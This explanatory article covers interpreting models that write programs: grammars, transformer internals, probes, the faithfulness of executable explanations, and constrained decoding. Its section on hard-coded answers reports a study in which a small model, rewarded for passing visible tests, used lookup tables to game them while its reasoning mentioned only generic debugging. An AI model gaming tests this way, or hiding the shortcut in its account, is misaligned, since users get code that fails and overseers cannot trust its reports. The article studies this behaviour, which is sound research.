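# Interpreting models that write programs, queries and proofs

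## What does it mean to interpret a model that writes programs?

Interpretability is a branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Researchers developed its methods largely on images and ordinary prose, but the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also write in formal languages. A *formal language* is a set of strings with rules exact enough for a procedure to decide whether a given string belongs to it. Python is a formal language, and a parser can accept or reject any string as Python and an interpreter can run what the parser accepts, whereas no comparable tools exist for English prose.

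Interpreting models that write programs matters now because models write a large share of working software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had authored more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The company's later stock-market filing put Claude's share of code contributions above 90% for September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), which adds that the filing does not define "contribution".

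The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic interpretability. Behavioural work examines only the model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic work examines the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. A programmer who runs tests on code that a model has written is doing behavioural work, while one who asks which activations led the model to write a plus sign is doing mechanistic work.

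### A one-line function

```python
def area(w, h): return w * (h + 1)
```

This function takes two values, `w` and `h`, and returns `w` multiplied by `h + 1`. Python first splits the line into its smallest units, called *tokens*. There are sixteen, not counting the end-of-line marker: `def`, `area`, `(`, `w`, `,`, `h`, `)`, `:`, `return`, `w`, `*`, `(`, `h`, `+`, `1`, `)`.

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rewriting rules that generate the well-formed strings of a language and give each string a tree structure. Three rules, somewhat simpler than Python's real ones, are enough to generate the expression after `return`. The vertical bar separates alternatives.

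```
sum   →  sum + term   |  term
term  →  term * atom  |  atom
atom  →  ( sum )      |  NAME  |  NUMBER
```

Generating the expression starts with `sum`, which becomes `term` and then `term * atom`. The `term` on the left becomes an `atom` and then the name `w`. The `atom` on the right becomes `( sum )`, the `sum` inside it becomes `sum + term`, and after a few more steps that `sum` and `term` become `h` and `1`. Because an `atom` can contain another `sum`, parentheses can nest to any depth.

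A parser works in the other direction, from the string back to the structure, and records the result as a *syntax tree* (in full, abstract syntax tree, or AST):

```
function area
├─ parameters: w, h
└─ return
   └─ *
      ├─ w
      └─ +
         ├─ h
         └─ 1
```

The tree omits the parentheses because the position of `+` below `*` carries the same information. Without parentheses in the code, the line would read `w * h + 1`, the grammar would put `+` at the top of the expression, and the function would compute something else. Conventions differ on how much of the text the tree retains. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether models encode such trees, keeps the tokens as leaves. It also points out that a syntax tree has labelled inner nodes that never appear among the input tokens. For example, "parameters" labels a node in this tree but occurs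 nowhere in the line of code.

Each value in the program has a *type*, such as integer or string, which determines the operations it allows. If `w` and `h` are integers, `h + 1` is an integer and so is the product. If `h` is the string `"ab"`, `h + 1` fails with an error, because Python has no rule for adding a number to a string. But if `w` is `"ab"` and `h` is 2, the function returns `"ababab"`, because multiplying a string by an integer repeats it. Python checks types when the program runs, while languages such as Java check most of them beforehand.

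What a program does when it runs is its *program semantics*, which one can state as the sequence of states the program passes through. A state here consists of the values of the variables and any intermediate results still waiting for use. For `area(3, 4)` the sequence is:

| Step | Variables | Intermediate results |
|---|---|---|
| start | w = 3, h = 4 | none |
| fetch `w` | w = 3, h = 4 | 3 |
| fetch `h` | w = 3, h = 4 | 3, 4 |
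| fetch `1` | w = 3, h = 4 | 3, 4, 1 |
| add | w = 3, h = 4 | 3, 5 |
| multiply | w = 3, h = 4 | 15 |

The function then returns 15, whereas the version without parentheses would return 13. None of this shows whether the function is right. Its name suggests the area of a rectangle, `w * h`, and only the person who asked for the function can say whether the `+ 1` is a mistake or a deliberate allowance for an extra row of tiles.

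### Other formal outputs

Besides programs in general-purpose languages, models write programs in small languages designed for a single job, such as moving a robot around a grid. They also write queries in SQL, the standard database language, in which `SELECT w * (h + 1) FROM rooms` computes the expression above for every row of a table. Models can also translate a sentence into a logical form, which restates its meaning in symbols that a machine can evaluate. For example, "which rooms are wider than three metres?" becomes something like "the set of x such that room(x) and width(x) > 3". Finally, models write proofs for proof assistants, which are programs that check a mathematical argument step by step. A proof assistant could verify, for instance, that w × (h + 1) equals w × h + w for all whole numbers.

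Programs, queries, logical forms and proofs all have tokens, a grammar and a tree. They differ more in what counts as running them. A query returns rows and a logical form returns an answer, whereas a proof usually just has to be accepted by the checker.

### How a transformer writes the line

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer that generates text takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the text so far ends in `return w * (h +`.

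The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From there on, each token position has a *residual stream*: a vector that every layer of the model reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Writing x₀ for the initial vectors and xₖ for the residual stream after layer k, Barez and colleagues give the computation as follows, leaving aside a rescaling step:

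```
x′ₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(xₖ₋₁)
xₖ  = x′ₖ  + MLPₖ(x′ₖ)
```

Since each step only adds to the residual stream, its final value is the initial vectors plus every layer's contribution. Much of interpretability depends on this fact, because it lets researchers ask how much one component contributed to a particular output.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a *query* vector and compares it with the *key* vectors of the positions up to that point, giving more weight to those that match better. It then adds a weighted mix of those positions' *value* vectors to the current position's residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates a well-known kind, the *induction head*, with a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. At the second "Aunt", the head attends to the token after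 the first "Aunt", which makes "Sally" a likely continuation. Such a head could plausibly help a model repeat a variable name.

The MLP acts on each position separately. It maps that position's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes information, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

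After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 4 for `1`, 2 for `w` and −1 for `)` give probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, the closing parenthesis gets some probability even though no valid Python can continue from `(h + )`. The software around the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

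Nothing in this procedure builds a syntax tree or keeps a table of variable values. If the model uses such structures, they must be somewhere in its activations, and it takes experiments to find out whether they are there.

Some of the models researchers have studied do not generate text from left to right. CodeBERT, one of five models in the study by Hernández López and colleagues, learned by filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Results on such a model are evidence about how a network represents code it reads, and they may not hold for a model that writes code from left to right.

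There is also a complication about the word "token". The model's vocabulary usually comes from the statistics of frequent character strings in a large body of text, with no reference to any grammar, so its tokens need not coincide with Python's. Here is how a model might divide part of the example:

| Division | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Python's | `area` · `(` · `w` · `,` · `h` · `)` · `:` |
| One a model might use | `area` · `(w` · `,` · ` h` · `):` |

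In the second row, the closing parenthesis shares a token with the colon, so the model has one activation vector per layer for the pair and none for the parenthesis alone. Conversely, a longer name such as `rectangle_area` is one unit in the grammar but may be several tokens in the model.

### Explaining the program and explaining the model

The whole account of `area` above explains the *program*, and it would be the same if a person had typed the line. Explaining the *model* means saying why this network, given this prompt, assigned a high probability to `+` after `h`. Perhaps the prompt mentioned a border around the rectangle. Perhaps the training data contained a nearly identical function, or an earlier function in the same file ended in `+ 1` and an induction head continued the pattern. Each of these possibilities would produce the same sixteen tokens, tree and result of 15, so analyzing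 the program cannot show which one occurred. Similarly, the fact that a parser can build a tree from a model's output is no evidence that the model built one.

Asking a model how it wrote a program is not a reliable way to find out. A model can add the comment "plus one for the border", which may describe the code sensibly but have nothing to do with how the model produced it. A *faithful explanation* describes the process that produced the output, rather than merely sounding right. Barez and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether language models have privileged access to their own computations, and concluded that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable. In one negative result they list, models predicted their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen, no better than they predicted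 that of other models.

### The tools

Some tools read a model's activations without changing them. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from those activations, such as whether the current token lies inside parentheses. The *logit lens* applies the model's final conversion to logits to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives a rough view of the next token the model would predict if it stopped there. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to represent activations using only a few features at a time from a large set. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each SAE feature will instead correspond to one recognisable concept.

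Finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it, a limit that both Barez and colleagues and Sawant and Krejčí emphasise for probes. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene. *Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, to see whether the output changes. For example, researchers might run a model on `def area(w, h): return w * (` and again with `k` in place of `h`, then copy a single activation from the second run into the first. If the model now writes `k`, that activation carried something that determines the name. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to change what it generates.

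A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as closing an open parenthesis. Most methods for finding circuits, as Barez and colleagues note, explain the choice of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise. A model makes roughly a dozen such choices to write even `area`.

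## How does studying code output differ from studying prose output?

Many interpretability experiments compare a model's activations with a known property of the text, such as which words form a phrase or whether a sentence is true. People usually have to label these properties in prose, but software can compute many properties of code. A parser can mark each token of the function `area` with its place in the syntax tree, an interpreter can list the intermediate results of `area(3, 4)`, and both can do the same for a million other functions.

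*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) uses computed labels of this kind as training data. The data start as recorded executions, which show the current line and any variables whose values have changed. A language model rewrites each record in English and gives the function's output as a Python value, so a one-line `assert` statement can check that value.

Human labels cost more and are easier to dispute. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to judge reasoning that a model had written as short commented programs. When the researchers reviewed the cases that workers had marked wrong, they found that 41.7% of those in a set of date problems were correct, as were all of those in a set of family-relationship problems. Some workers had thought the code misused a Python date library, which one can check by running the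 code.

Code also differs from prose in how tightly the text so far constrains the next token. "The room measures" could continue with a number, "roughly" or "about". After `def area(w, h)`, Python's grammar allows only a colon or the arrow that introduces a return type, ignoring spaces. After `assert area(3, 4) ==`, the grammar allows many expressions, but if the line ends with a single number, that number has to be 12 for the test to pass.

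A single right token gives researchers a definite quantity to explain. Without its inner parentheses, `area(3, 4)` would return 13, so one can ask how strongly the model prefers 15 to 13. Softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels, leaving the difference between two logits:

```
log( P(15) / P(13) ) = logit(15) − logit(13)
```

If the logits for 15 and 13 are 6 and 4, the model makes 15 about 7.4 times as probable as 13. Researchers can patch an activation and measure how much the logit difference changes. When a sentence has twenty acceptable continuations, no single pair of tokens captures the choice this way. But many choices in code are just as open, such as whether to name a variable `w` or `width`.

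Small errors do more damage in code than in prose. A misspelt word rarely stops a reader from following a paragraph, but a missing parenthesis can stop a program from running. In one experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the OpenAI model Codex (code-davinci-002) answered general-knowledge questions from the StrategyQA dataset. It got 72.5% right when it reasoned in English and 63.0% when it had to write part of its reasoning in Datalog, a logic programming language that is rare in training data. The researchers examined the questions that Codex answered correctly only in English and traced 29% of the errors to syntax.

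Other errors leave a valid program that does the wrong thing. With `-` in place of `+`, `area(3, 4)` returns 9 and Python raises no error. A model's average accuracy over tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether its code works, since one wrong token out of sixteen may make the program useless.

Finally, programs with different text can have exactly the same meaning. `w * (h + 1)` and `w * h + w` have different syntax trees but give the same result for all whole numbers, whereas removing the parentheses from the first changes what it computes. Prose has paraphrases too, but whether two sentences mean exactly the same thing is a matter of judgement. We can define two programs as equivalent if they give the same result on every input. One counterexample disproves equivalence and a proof can establish it, although no procedure can decide the question for every pair of programs. Researchers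 can vary a program's text while keeping its meaning fixed, or the reverse, which helps when they probe a model for the states a program passes through.

### What code shares with prose

Much of a typical program is natural language. Python would run `area` the same way if it were named `f` and its parameters `a` and `b`, but the names may affect the model that writes the code. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had a model solve arithmetic word problems by writing short Python programs. With descriptive names such as `bagel_cost`, it solved 71.8% of the problems. With single letters the rate fell to 59.0%, and adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. An account of how the model writes code would miss whatever produced these differences if it covered only grammar and arithmetic.

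Names in code can also be misleading. The function name `area` is a mild example. In its prompt for rewriting executions in English, *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* warns that bugs may stop the code from doing what its names suggest.

A model can encode correct information about a program and still write a fluent but false description of it in the same output. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained GPT-2, an early and small language model, to accompany code with an explanation and structured tags whose correct values a program could compute. The model learned to produce the right tags, and its hidden states encoded the information in them, but its explanations described unrelated algorithms. They gave the correct time complexity (how running time grows with input size) in only about 18% of cases, while guessing among the three options would have given 33%. A stronger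 model would presumably write better explanations.

The request is usually in prose too. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes code generation as a process in which the model proposes programs and a compiler, type checker or set of tests confirms them. These tools can confirm only what someone has written in a form they can check. For example, the test `area(0, 4) == 0` passes whether or not the `+ 1` belongs in the function. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that an interpreter will run a wrong program as written, so mistakes in turning a problem into code go unnoticed.

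### Is an executed program its own explanation?

Another apparent advantage of code over prose is that when a model answers a question by writing a program that an interpreter runs, the program seems to be a complete and accurate explanation of the answer. Researchers have made this argument in several forms since 2022, but how much it establishes depends on which part of the process one wants to explain.

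In *chain-of-thought prompting*, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, but the answer need not follow from those steps. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a model works through a word problem about a boy selling toys, reaches a total of $200, and then gives the answer as 0. Finding out whether an answer depends on the written steps takes experiments, such as inserting mistakes into the steps to see whether the answer changes. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the results of this test vary widely and that larger models tend to be less faithful.

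PAL, short for program-aided language models, improves accuracy by having the model write a program and an interpreter do the calculation. For example, when asked how much money Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each, the model writes assignments and arithmetic, and Python computes the answer, $8. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 72.0% this way and 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. When Gao and colleagues put much larger numbers into the problems, the program-writing version still solved about 61%, while chain of thought dropped to a little over 20%. They compared 25 chains of thought with and without the large numbers and found nearly identical wording in 16, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of failure. Codex solved only 23.2% of the original problems when it had to predict the result of its own program without an interpreter,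 so it evidently could not do the interpreter's work reliably.

Lyu and colleagues turned a similar method into a claim about explanation. Their system has two stages:

```
question → program     (a language model translates)
program  → answer      (a deterministic solver executes)
```

The researchers argue that because the answer comes from executing the program, the program is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation of how the system reached it. They applied the idea to mathematics, general-knowledge questions, robot planning and family relationships, with a suitable solver for each. When Codex always chose the most probable token, the system was more accurate on eight of ten datasets than all three other prompting methods they tested. Removing the solver and letting Codex predict the answers lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 50.8 percentage points, but slightly improved results on the robot-planning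 tasks, where each step of the plan corresponds directly to a line the model has already written. OpenAI withdrew the version of Codex they used in March 2023, so most other researchers can no longer repeat the experiments.

The guarantee is sound, but it covers only the step from program to answer. The paper describes the translation stage as "still opaque". This is a major limitation for interpretability, because the language model works only in the translation stage, and the step with the guarantee contains no neural network. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether an apple would sink in water. The model writes that an apple's density is about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre and that water's is 1, and the solver compares them and returns "No". The program shows how the answer follows from the densities, but not where the model got 0.75 or why it chose to compare densities.

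The guarantee does not cover the program's comments either. The solver ignores them, and nothing in the main experiments forced them to agree with the code. Anyone who reads only the English comments is therefore trusting prose that may not describe what the program does.

A faithful program can also be wrong. When the crowd workers judged programs that had led to correct answers, they found the reasoning fully correct in only 66.7% of cases for StrategyQA, whose questions have two possible answers. For example, Codex correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic problems for a symbolic solver, calls the reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition conflates faithfulness with correctness.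 If the model mistranslates the problem, the solver works on a different problem, but its steps still accurately show how it reached its answer.

Later work uses the idea of an executable explanation more loosely. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), a model answers questions about a document by writing function calls whose arguments are numbered sentences, such as a call to paraphrase sentence 1. The calls record which sentences were used in the answer, but they explain less about its wording because paraphrasing, unlike addition, has no fixed procedure.

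*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) presents *Program Trace Prompting*, in which a model writes what looks like a trace, or record, of a program's execution without an interpreter running any code. The prompt describes some Python functions and shows example calls with their return values, but omits the functions' code. The model then writes a similar trace for a new problem, generating the return values itself. With Anthropic's Sonnet 3, accuracy averaged 86.4% over 23 varied tasks, against 85.5% for chain of thought. In the traces, 99.3% of function calls were well formed, and most of the syntax errors came from incorrectly escaped characters in strings, such as quotation marks.

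The rigid format makes mistakes easier to locate. Researchers checked the traces with wrong final answers by hand and found a specific wrong step in 77.8% of them. In the rest, each step looked right but the sequence was wrong, often because the model had copied a value from the wrong place.

A trace that looks like a program's execution may misrepresent what information the model used. Cohen and Cohen call a step *modular* if its output depends only on the function and its stated inputs, as in an ordinary Python function. In one of their tasks, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. It looks up the athlete's sport, then the sport the action belongs to, and passes both to a function that compares them. The researchers removed the first sport from the comparison's inputs, which would have made the comparison impossible if the step were modular. Accuracy barely changed,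 from 97.4% to 98.4%, because the model could still read the missing sport earlier in the trace. When they made the model carry out the step from its stated input alone, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time.

This step was deliberately broken, and non-modular behaviour was rare elsewhere. Only three of 25 steps from 12 language tasks changed significantly when the researchers forced them to be modular. The test can detect a dependence on hidden information but cannot rule it out. A real interpreter would not have this problem, because a function that never receives the first sport cannot compare it.

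Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, defines an *executable explanation* as a sequence of steps that each specify an operation, without revealing any intermediate values or the final answer. A separate verifier receives the steps but not the original question, and tries to recover the answer. The verifier combines a language model, which interprets the steps, with conventional tools such as arithmetic solvers. The main measure is *execution consistency*:

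```
execution consistency = answers correct both originally and under blind execution
                        ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                                      answers correct originally
```

With GPT-4o-mini both writing and interpreting the steps, average consistency over four prompting methods was 98.1% on GSM8K and 94.9% on CRUXEval, a benchmark on executing short programs. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, it was 38.5%. These figures exclude questions the model got wrong, which were more than half of CRUXEval. Consistency also depended on the prompt. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, switching from chain of thought to a prompt that asked the model to plan before solving changed accuracy only slightly, from 71.5% to 70.0%, but lowered consistency from 95.8% to 45.7%.

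Yang presents the measure as an audit of faithfulness, but it more directly tests whether the steps are *sufficient* to reach the answer. A model could arrive at an answer by one route and then write down another valid method, and the verifier would still succeed. Failure is also ambiguous, because the steps for a HotpotQA question may omit a fact that the model used and, as Yang notes, the verifier is only as reliable as the language model inside it.

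*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) distinguishes unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. The paper examines a common test that plants a hint in the question and counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the chain does not mention it. Across three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, at least 80% of chains failed. But many of the failed chains, more than half in some models, passed other measures of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any readable account of a transformer's computation has to leave things out, and that an omission does not make the rest false. In these terms, a program that an interpreter has run is a complete account of the final calculation but an incomplete account of the whole system. A longer or more detailed program would not fill the gap, because it would still omit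 the model's reason for writing it.

The same gap affects proposals for models to justify their code in words. *Position* (2025) argues that coding systems should supply justifications that both reflect the system's internal process and can be checked automatically against the code. This check can show that a justification fits the program, but showing that it reflects the internal process requires evidence about the model.

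### A program that hard-codes the answers

Suppose a prompt asks for the `area` function, describes the extra row of tiles, and includes two tests: `area(3, 4)` should return 15 and `area(2, 5)` should return 12. The model writes:

```python
def area(w, h):
    answers = {(3, 4): 15, (2, 5): 12}
    return answers[(w, h)]
```

Both tests pass. For `area(4, 4)`, where the correct result is 20, the function stops with an error. Python got 15 by looking up the pair (3, 4) in a table, and the program is an entirely faithful explanation of that step. Anyone who reads the code can also see the shortcut. But the program does not show how 15 got into the table. The model may have copied it from the test, or it may have multiplied 3 by 5 in its activations and written down the result. In the second case, the calculation happened inside the model, which the program does not describe.

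An even shorter program, `answer = 15`, would meet the formal condition for a faithful explanation in the two-stage system of Lyu and colleagues, since a deterministic interpreter executes it and returns the answer. The guarantee is therefore more informative the more work the program leaves to the interpreter. Their results suggest that the programs left it a good deal of work on GSM8K. Removing the solver lowered Codex's score by 50 points, which would not have happened if Codex had often worked out the answers itself and written them in as constants.

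A correct answer doesn't show that a program's reasoning is faithful. In *Fact*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo write programs that answer questions about images, and kept the execution traces of those that gave the expected answer for training other models. They claim that a right answer guarantees that the program's reasoning is faithful. But a program that ignored the image and always returned "yes" would pass this check whenever the expected answer was "yes".

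Hard-coding also happens in practice. In coding experiments reported in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by rewarding solutions that passed a set of visible tests. Under every training method they tried, the model could earn high rewards by exploiting the tests' expected values, and many of its solutions failed hidden tests of the same task. With standard training, the model often used a lookup table while its chain of thought contained only generic remarks about debugging, so the code was a better guide to the shortcut than the prose. Three modified training methods led the model to mention the table more often in its reasoning, but they did not necessarily stop it from using one.

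Hidden tests show that such a program fails to generalise, but not how the model produced the table. To find out, a researcher could change the expected value in the prompt from 15 to 16 without changing the description of the tiles. If the table then contained 16, that would be good evidence that the model had copied the value. Activation patching at the position of that number could then show which layers carried it into the program.

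## What can a grammar check, and what can it not?

The lookup-table version of `area` parsed, ran and passed both tests in the prompt. It failed only on an input that the tests did not include. Software can check a program at several levels, and a program that passes one may fail the next. Here are four faulty versions of the line after `def area(w, h):`, each with the first check it fails.

| Line | First check to reject it |
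|---|---|
| `return w * (h + 1` | parser |
| `return w * (height + 1)` | name resolution |
| `return w * (h + "1")` | type check |
| `return w * (h - 1)` | test |

If a bracket is never closed, Python cannot build a syntax tree and will not run any of the file. A program that parses belongs to the language, but the parser cannot show how the model produced the closing bracket. The model may have kept count of the open brackets, or it may have reproduced a common line ending in `+ 1)`. We need other experiments to find out whether its hidden states contain the grammar.

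The grammar accepts both `height` and `h`. When the supply of possible names is unlimited, a context-free grammar cannot require each name to match a definition elsewhere in the program. That requires *name resolution*, which links each use of a name to its definition. Python does this when the line runs and stops with an error if it finds no `height`, while some code-checking tools do it beforehand. Code passes this check if every name refers to something, even if it is the wrong thing, so `w * (w + 1)` passes too. The model may also write the correct `h` without using the parameter list, because `h` often follows `w` in code.

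A type check depends on which types the program declares. If the function begins `def area(w: int, h: int)`, a type checker rejects `h + "1"` without running it. If the function declares no types, the checker generally has to accept the line, because a caller might pass a string as `h`. Passing the check shows that the operations suit the declared types, but it doesn't show whether the model encoded the type of `h` or whether `+ 1` was just much more common than `+ "1"` in its training data. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that about 94% of compilation errors in model-written TypeScript violate the type system and only about 6% are purely syntactic.

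The line with `h - 1` parses, uses known names and multiplies integers. Only a test such as `area(3, 4) == 15` reveals the error, because the function returns 9. Passing a test shows that the result is right for one input, and the model may have copied that result from the prompt. In the experiments by Biagiola and colleagues, many programs passed every check except the tests. On 159 short TypeScript problems, 98.1% of Qwen-2.5-32B's programs compiled and 82.3% passed all their tests. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 91.8% and 35.7%.

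A proof checker can cover every input at once. Given a formal proof that `area(w, h)` equals w × (h + 1) for all whole numbers, it checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If the checker has no bugs, any proof it accepts establishes the theorem as stated. The theorem may still be the wrong one, as it would be here if the user wanted `w * h`. The result also doesn't show how the model found the proof, which might have been its first attempt or its thousandth. Researchers can still use results from a checker such as Lean's as labels for experiments.

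### The limit set by Rice's theorem

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program computes the right function. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it while others don't.

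A version of `area` shows why. Suppose `p` is some other program that takes no input:

```python
def area(w, h):
    p()
    return w * (h + 1)
```

This function returns w × (h + 1) if `p` finishes, and never returns if `p` runs forever. A checker that could always decide whether the function is correct could therefore decide whether any program `p` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

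The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program, and for restricted languages the problem may be easy. If a function only adds and multiplies whole numbers, as the original `area` does, one can multiply out the expression and compare coefficients. For general programs, every practical check has a limitation. Type checkers reject some harmless programs, such as one with `h + "1"` in a branch that never runs. Tests accept some wrong programs. A proof checker needs somebody to supply a proof, and a correct program may come without one.

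### The probability of admissible tokens

A grammar can reveal more about a model if researchers apply it to the model's probabilities as well as to its finished output. A next token is *admissible* if the text can still be completed into a valid string after it. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, define the set of admissible tokens after a given prefix in this way. After `return w * (h +`, the set includes `1`, `w`, `(` and even `-`, because `h + -1` is valid Python, but it excludes `)`. Adding up the model's probabilities over the set gives a measure of how well the model has learned the syntax at that point:

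```
admissible probability = sum of P(token | prefix) over all admissible tokens
```

In the invented three-token vocabulary from the first section, the model gave `1` about 88%, `w` about 12% and `)` about 0.6%. The admissible probability is about 99.4%, and the remaining 0.6% is the chance of an immediate syntax error. Counting syntax errors in finished programs would usually miss such a small chance and would give one result per program instead of one per token.

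The same value of the measure can mean more at one position than at another, because the grammar allows more tokens at some positions. Inside a comment almost every token is admissible, so a value of 99% means little. It is informative after `def area(w, h)`, where only a colon or an arrow can follow, apart from spaces. A grammar check also detects some mistakes late. Python allows line breaks inside brackets, so a new line is admissible after `return w * (h + 1`. If a model omits the closing bracket, the check finds no error until the model writes something like `def` to start the next function.

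A model that has learned the syntax can still get a low value. It may have finished the code and be about to explain it in English, which the grammar does not allow, or nobody may have told it what the grammar permits. Tuccio and colleagues illustrate the second case with a model that gives most of its probability to "great" and "huge", which are reasonable English words but are not in the grammar's vocabulary. The model had no way to infer this restriction.

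### How constrained decoding works

Many systems use the set of admissible tokens to prevent syntax errors. In *constrained decoding*, the software around the model gives inadmissible tokens a probability of zero. Each token takes four steps:

1. An incremental parser, which can process a program piece by piece, updates its record of where the text so far stands in the grammar.
2. From that record, the software works out which tokens in the model's vocabulary are admissible. The resulting list of ones and zeros is the *mask*.
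3. The software sets the probability of every inadmissible token to zero and divides the others by their total, so that they again add up to one. This is *renormalisation*.
4. It picks a token from the new distribution and appends it to the text.

The total in the third step is the admissible probability:

```
masked P(token) = P(token) / admissible probability    if the token is admissible
                = 0                                    otherwise
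```

Working out the mask is hard because the model's tokens and the grammar's tokens have different boundaries. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small language for operations on bits. A model writing `(bvand s t)` has so far produced `(`, `b` and `v`. The parser has not moved since the bracket, because it advances only when an operator is complete. A second component, the *lexer*, groups characters into the grammar's tokens, and its state shows that only `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` are still possible. Some tools get this tracking wrong. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which presents one such tool, reports that others often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

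Masking does not guarantee complete output. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model can keep opening brackets, each allowed by the grammar, until it reaches its length limit.

For anyone studying the model, a more serious problem is that renormalisation hides how unlikely the admissible tokens were. Compare two invented models after `return w * (h +`:

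| | P(`1`) | P(`w`) | P(`)`) | Masked P(`1`) | Masked P(`w`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 88% | 12% |
| Model B | 0.88% | 0.12% | 99% | 88% | 12% |

Models A and B behave identically under the mask, even though without it B would almost always write a syntax error here and A almost never would. Tuccio and colleagues therefore score candidate outputs by the model's unmasked probabilities. Masked probabilities could give a high score to a valid sequence made of tokens that were very unlikely before masking.

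### Five bits, with and without a mask

Masking can also change which valid outputs the model produces. Özgü and colleagues demonstrate this with a grammar that accepts only `00000` and the sixteen five-bit strings that begin with 1.

Suppose the model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at every position, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. If we discard the invalid strings and keep the model's proportions among the rest, each of the 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17. Masking gives a different result. Both bits are allowed at the start, so the software picks 0 half the time. The mask then allows only 0s, so `00000` comes out with probability 1/2.

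This happens because the mask records whether a valid completion exists, but not how probable one is. An initial 0 leads to a valid string only if the model then generates four more 0s, which has probability 1/16. An initial 1 always leads to a valid string, but the mask allows both bits without accounting for this difference.

The admissible probabilities contain what is needed to undo the distortion. Along `00000` they are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, with a product of 1/16. Along any string that begins with 1, the product is 1. Multiplying each outcome's masked probability by its product gives:

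```
00000                :  1/2 × 1/16  =   1/32
all strings with 1…  :  1/2 × 1     =  16/32
share of 00000       :  (1/32) / (17/32)  =  1/17
```

The total, 17/32, is the probability that the model would have produced a valid string without any mask.

The grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. With the grammar imposed by masking, it complied only 30% of the time, because a string that began with 0 also had to end in 0. Someone who examined only the masked outputs might conclude that the model could not follow a simple instruction.

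### Grammar-aligned decoding and later corrections

Park and colleagues gave the name *grammar-aligned decoding* to the task of sampling valid strings in the model's own proportions. They define the *expected future grammaticality* of a prefix, written c, as the probability that the model would complete it into a valid string if nothing constrained it. The correct probability of the next token is then proportional to

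```
P(token | prefix) × c(prefix followed by token)
```

In the five-bit example, c is 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1, so the first bit should be 0 with probability 1/17. Ordinary masking treats every value of c above zero as 1.

Calculating c exactly is impractical for a real model, because it means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by generating freely and discarding invalid outputs, but it may be very slow if few outputs are valid. Park and colleagues' ASAp algorithm starts with ordinary masking and updates its estimates of c after each sample. Once it has generated `00000`, it uses the probability that the mask removed at each step to lower its estimate of c after an initial 0 from 1 to 1/16. With enough samples, its estimates converge to the true values.

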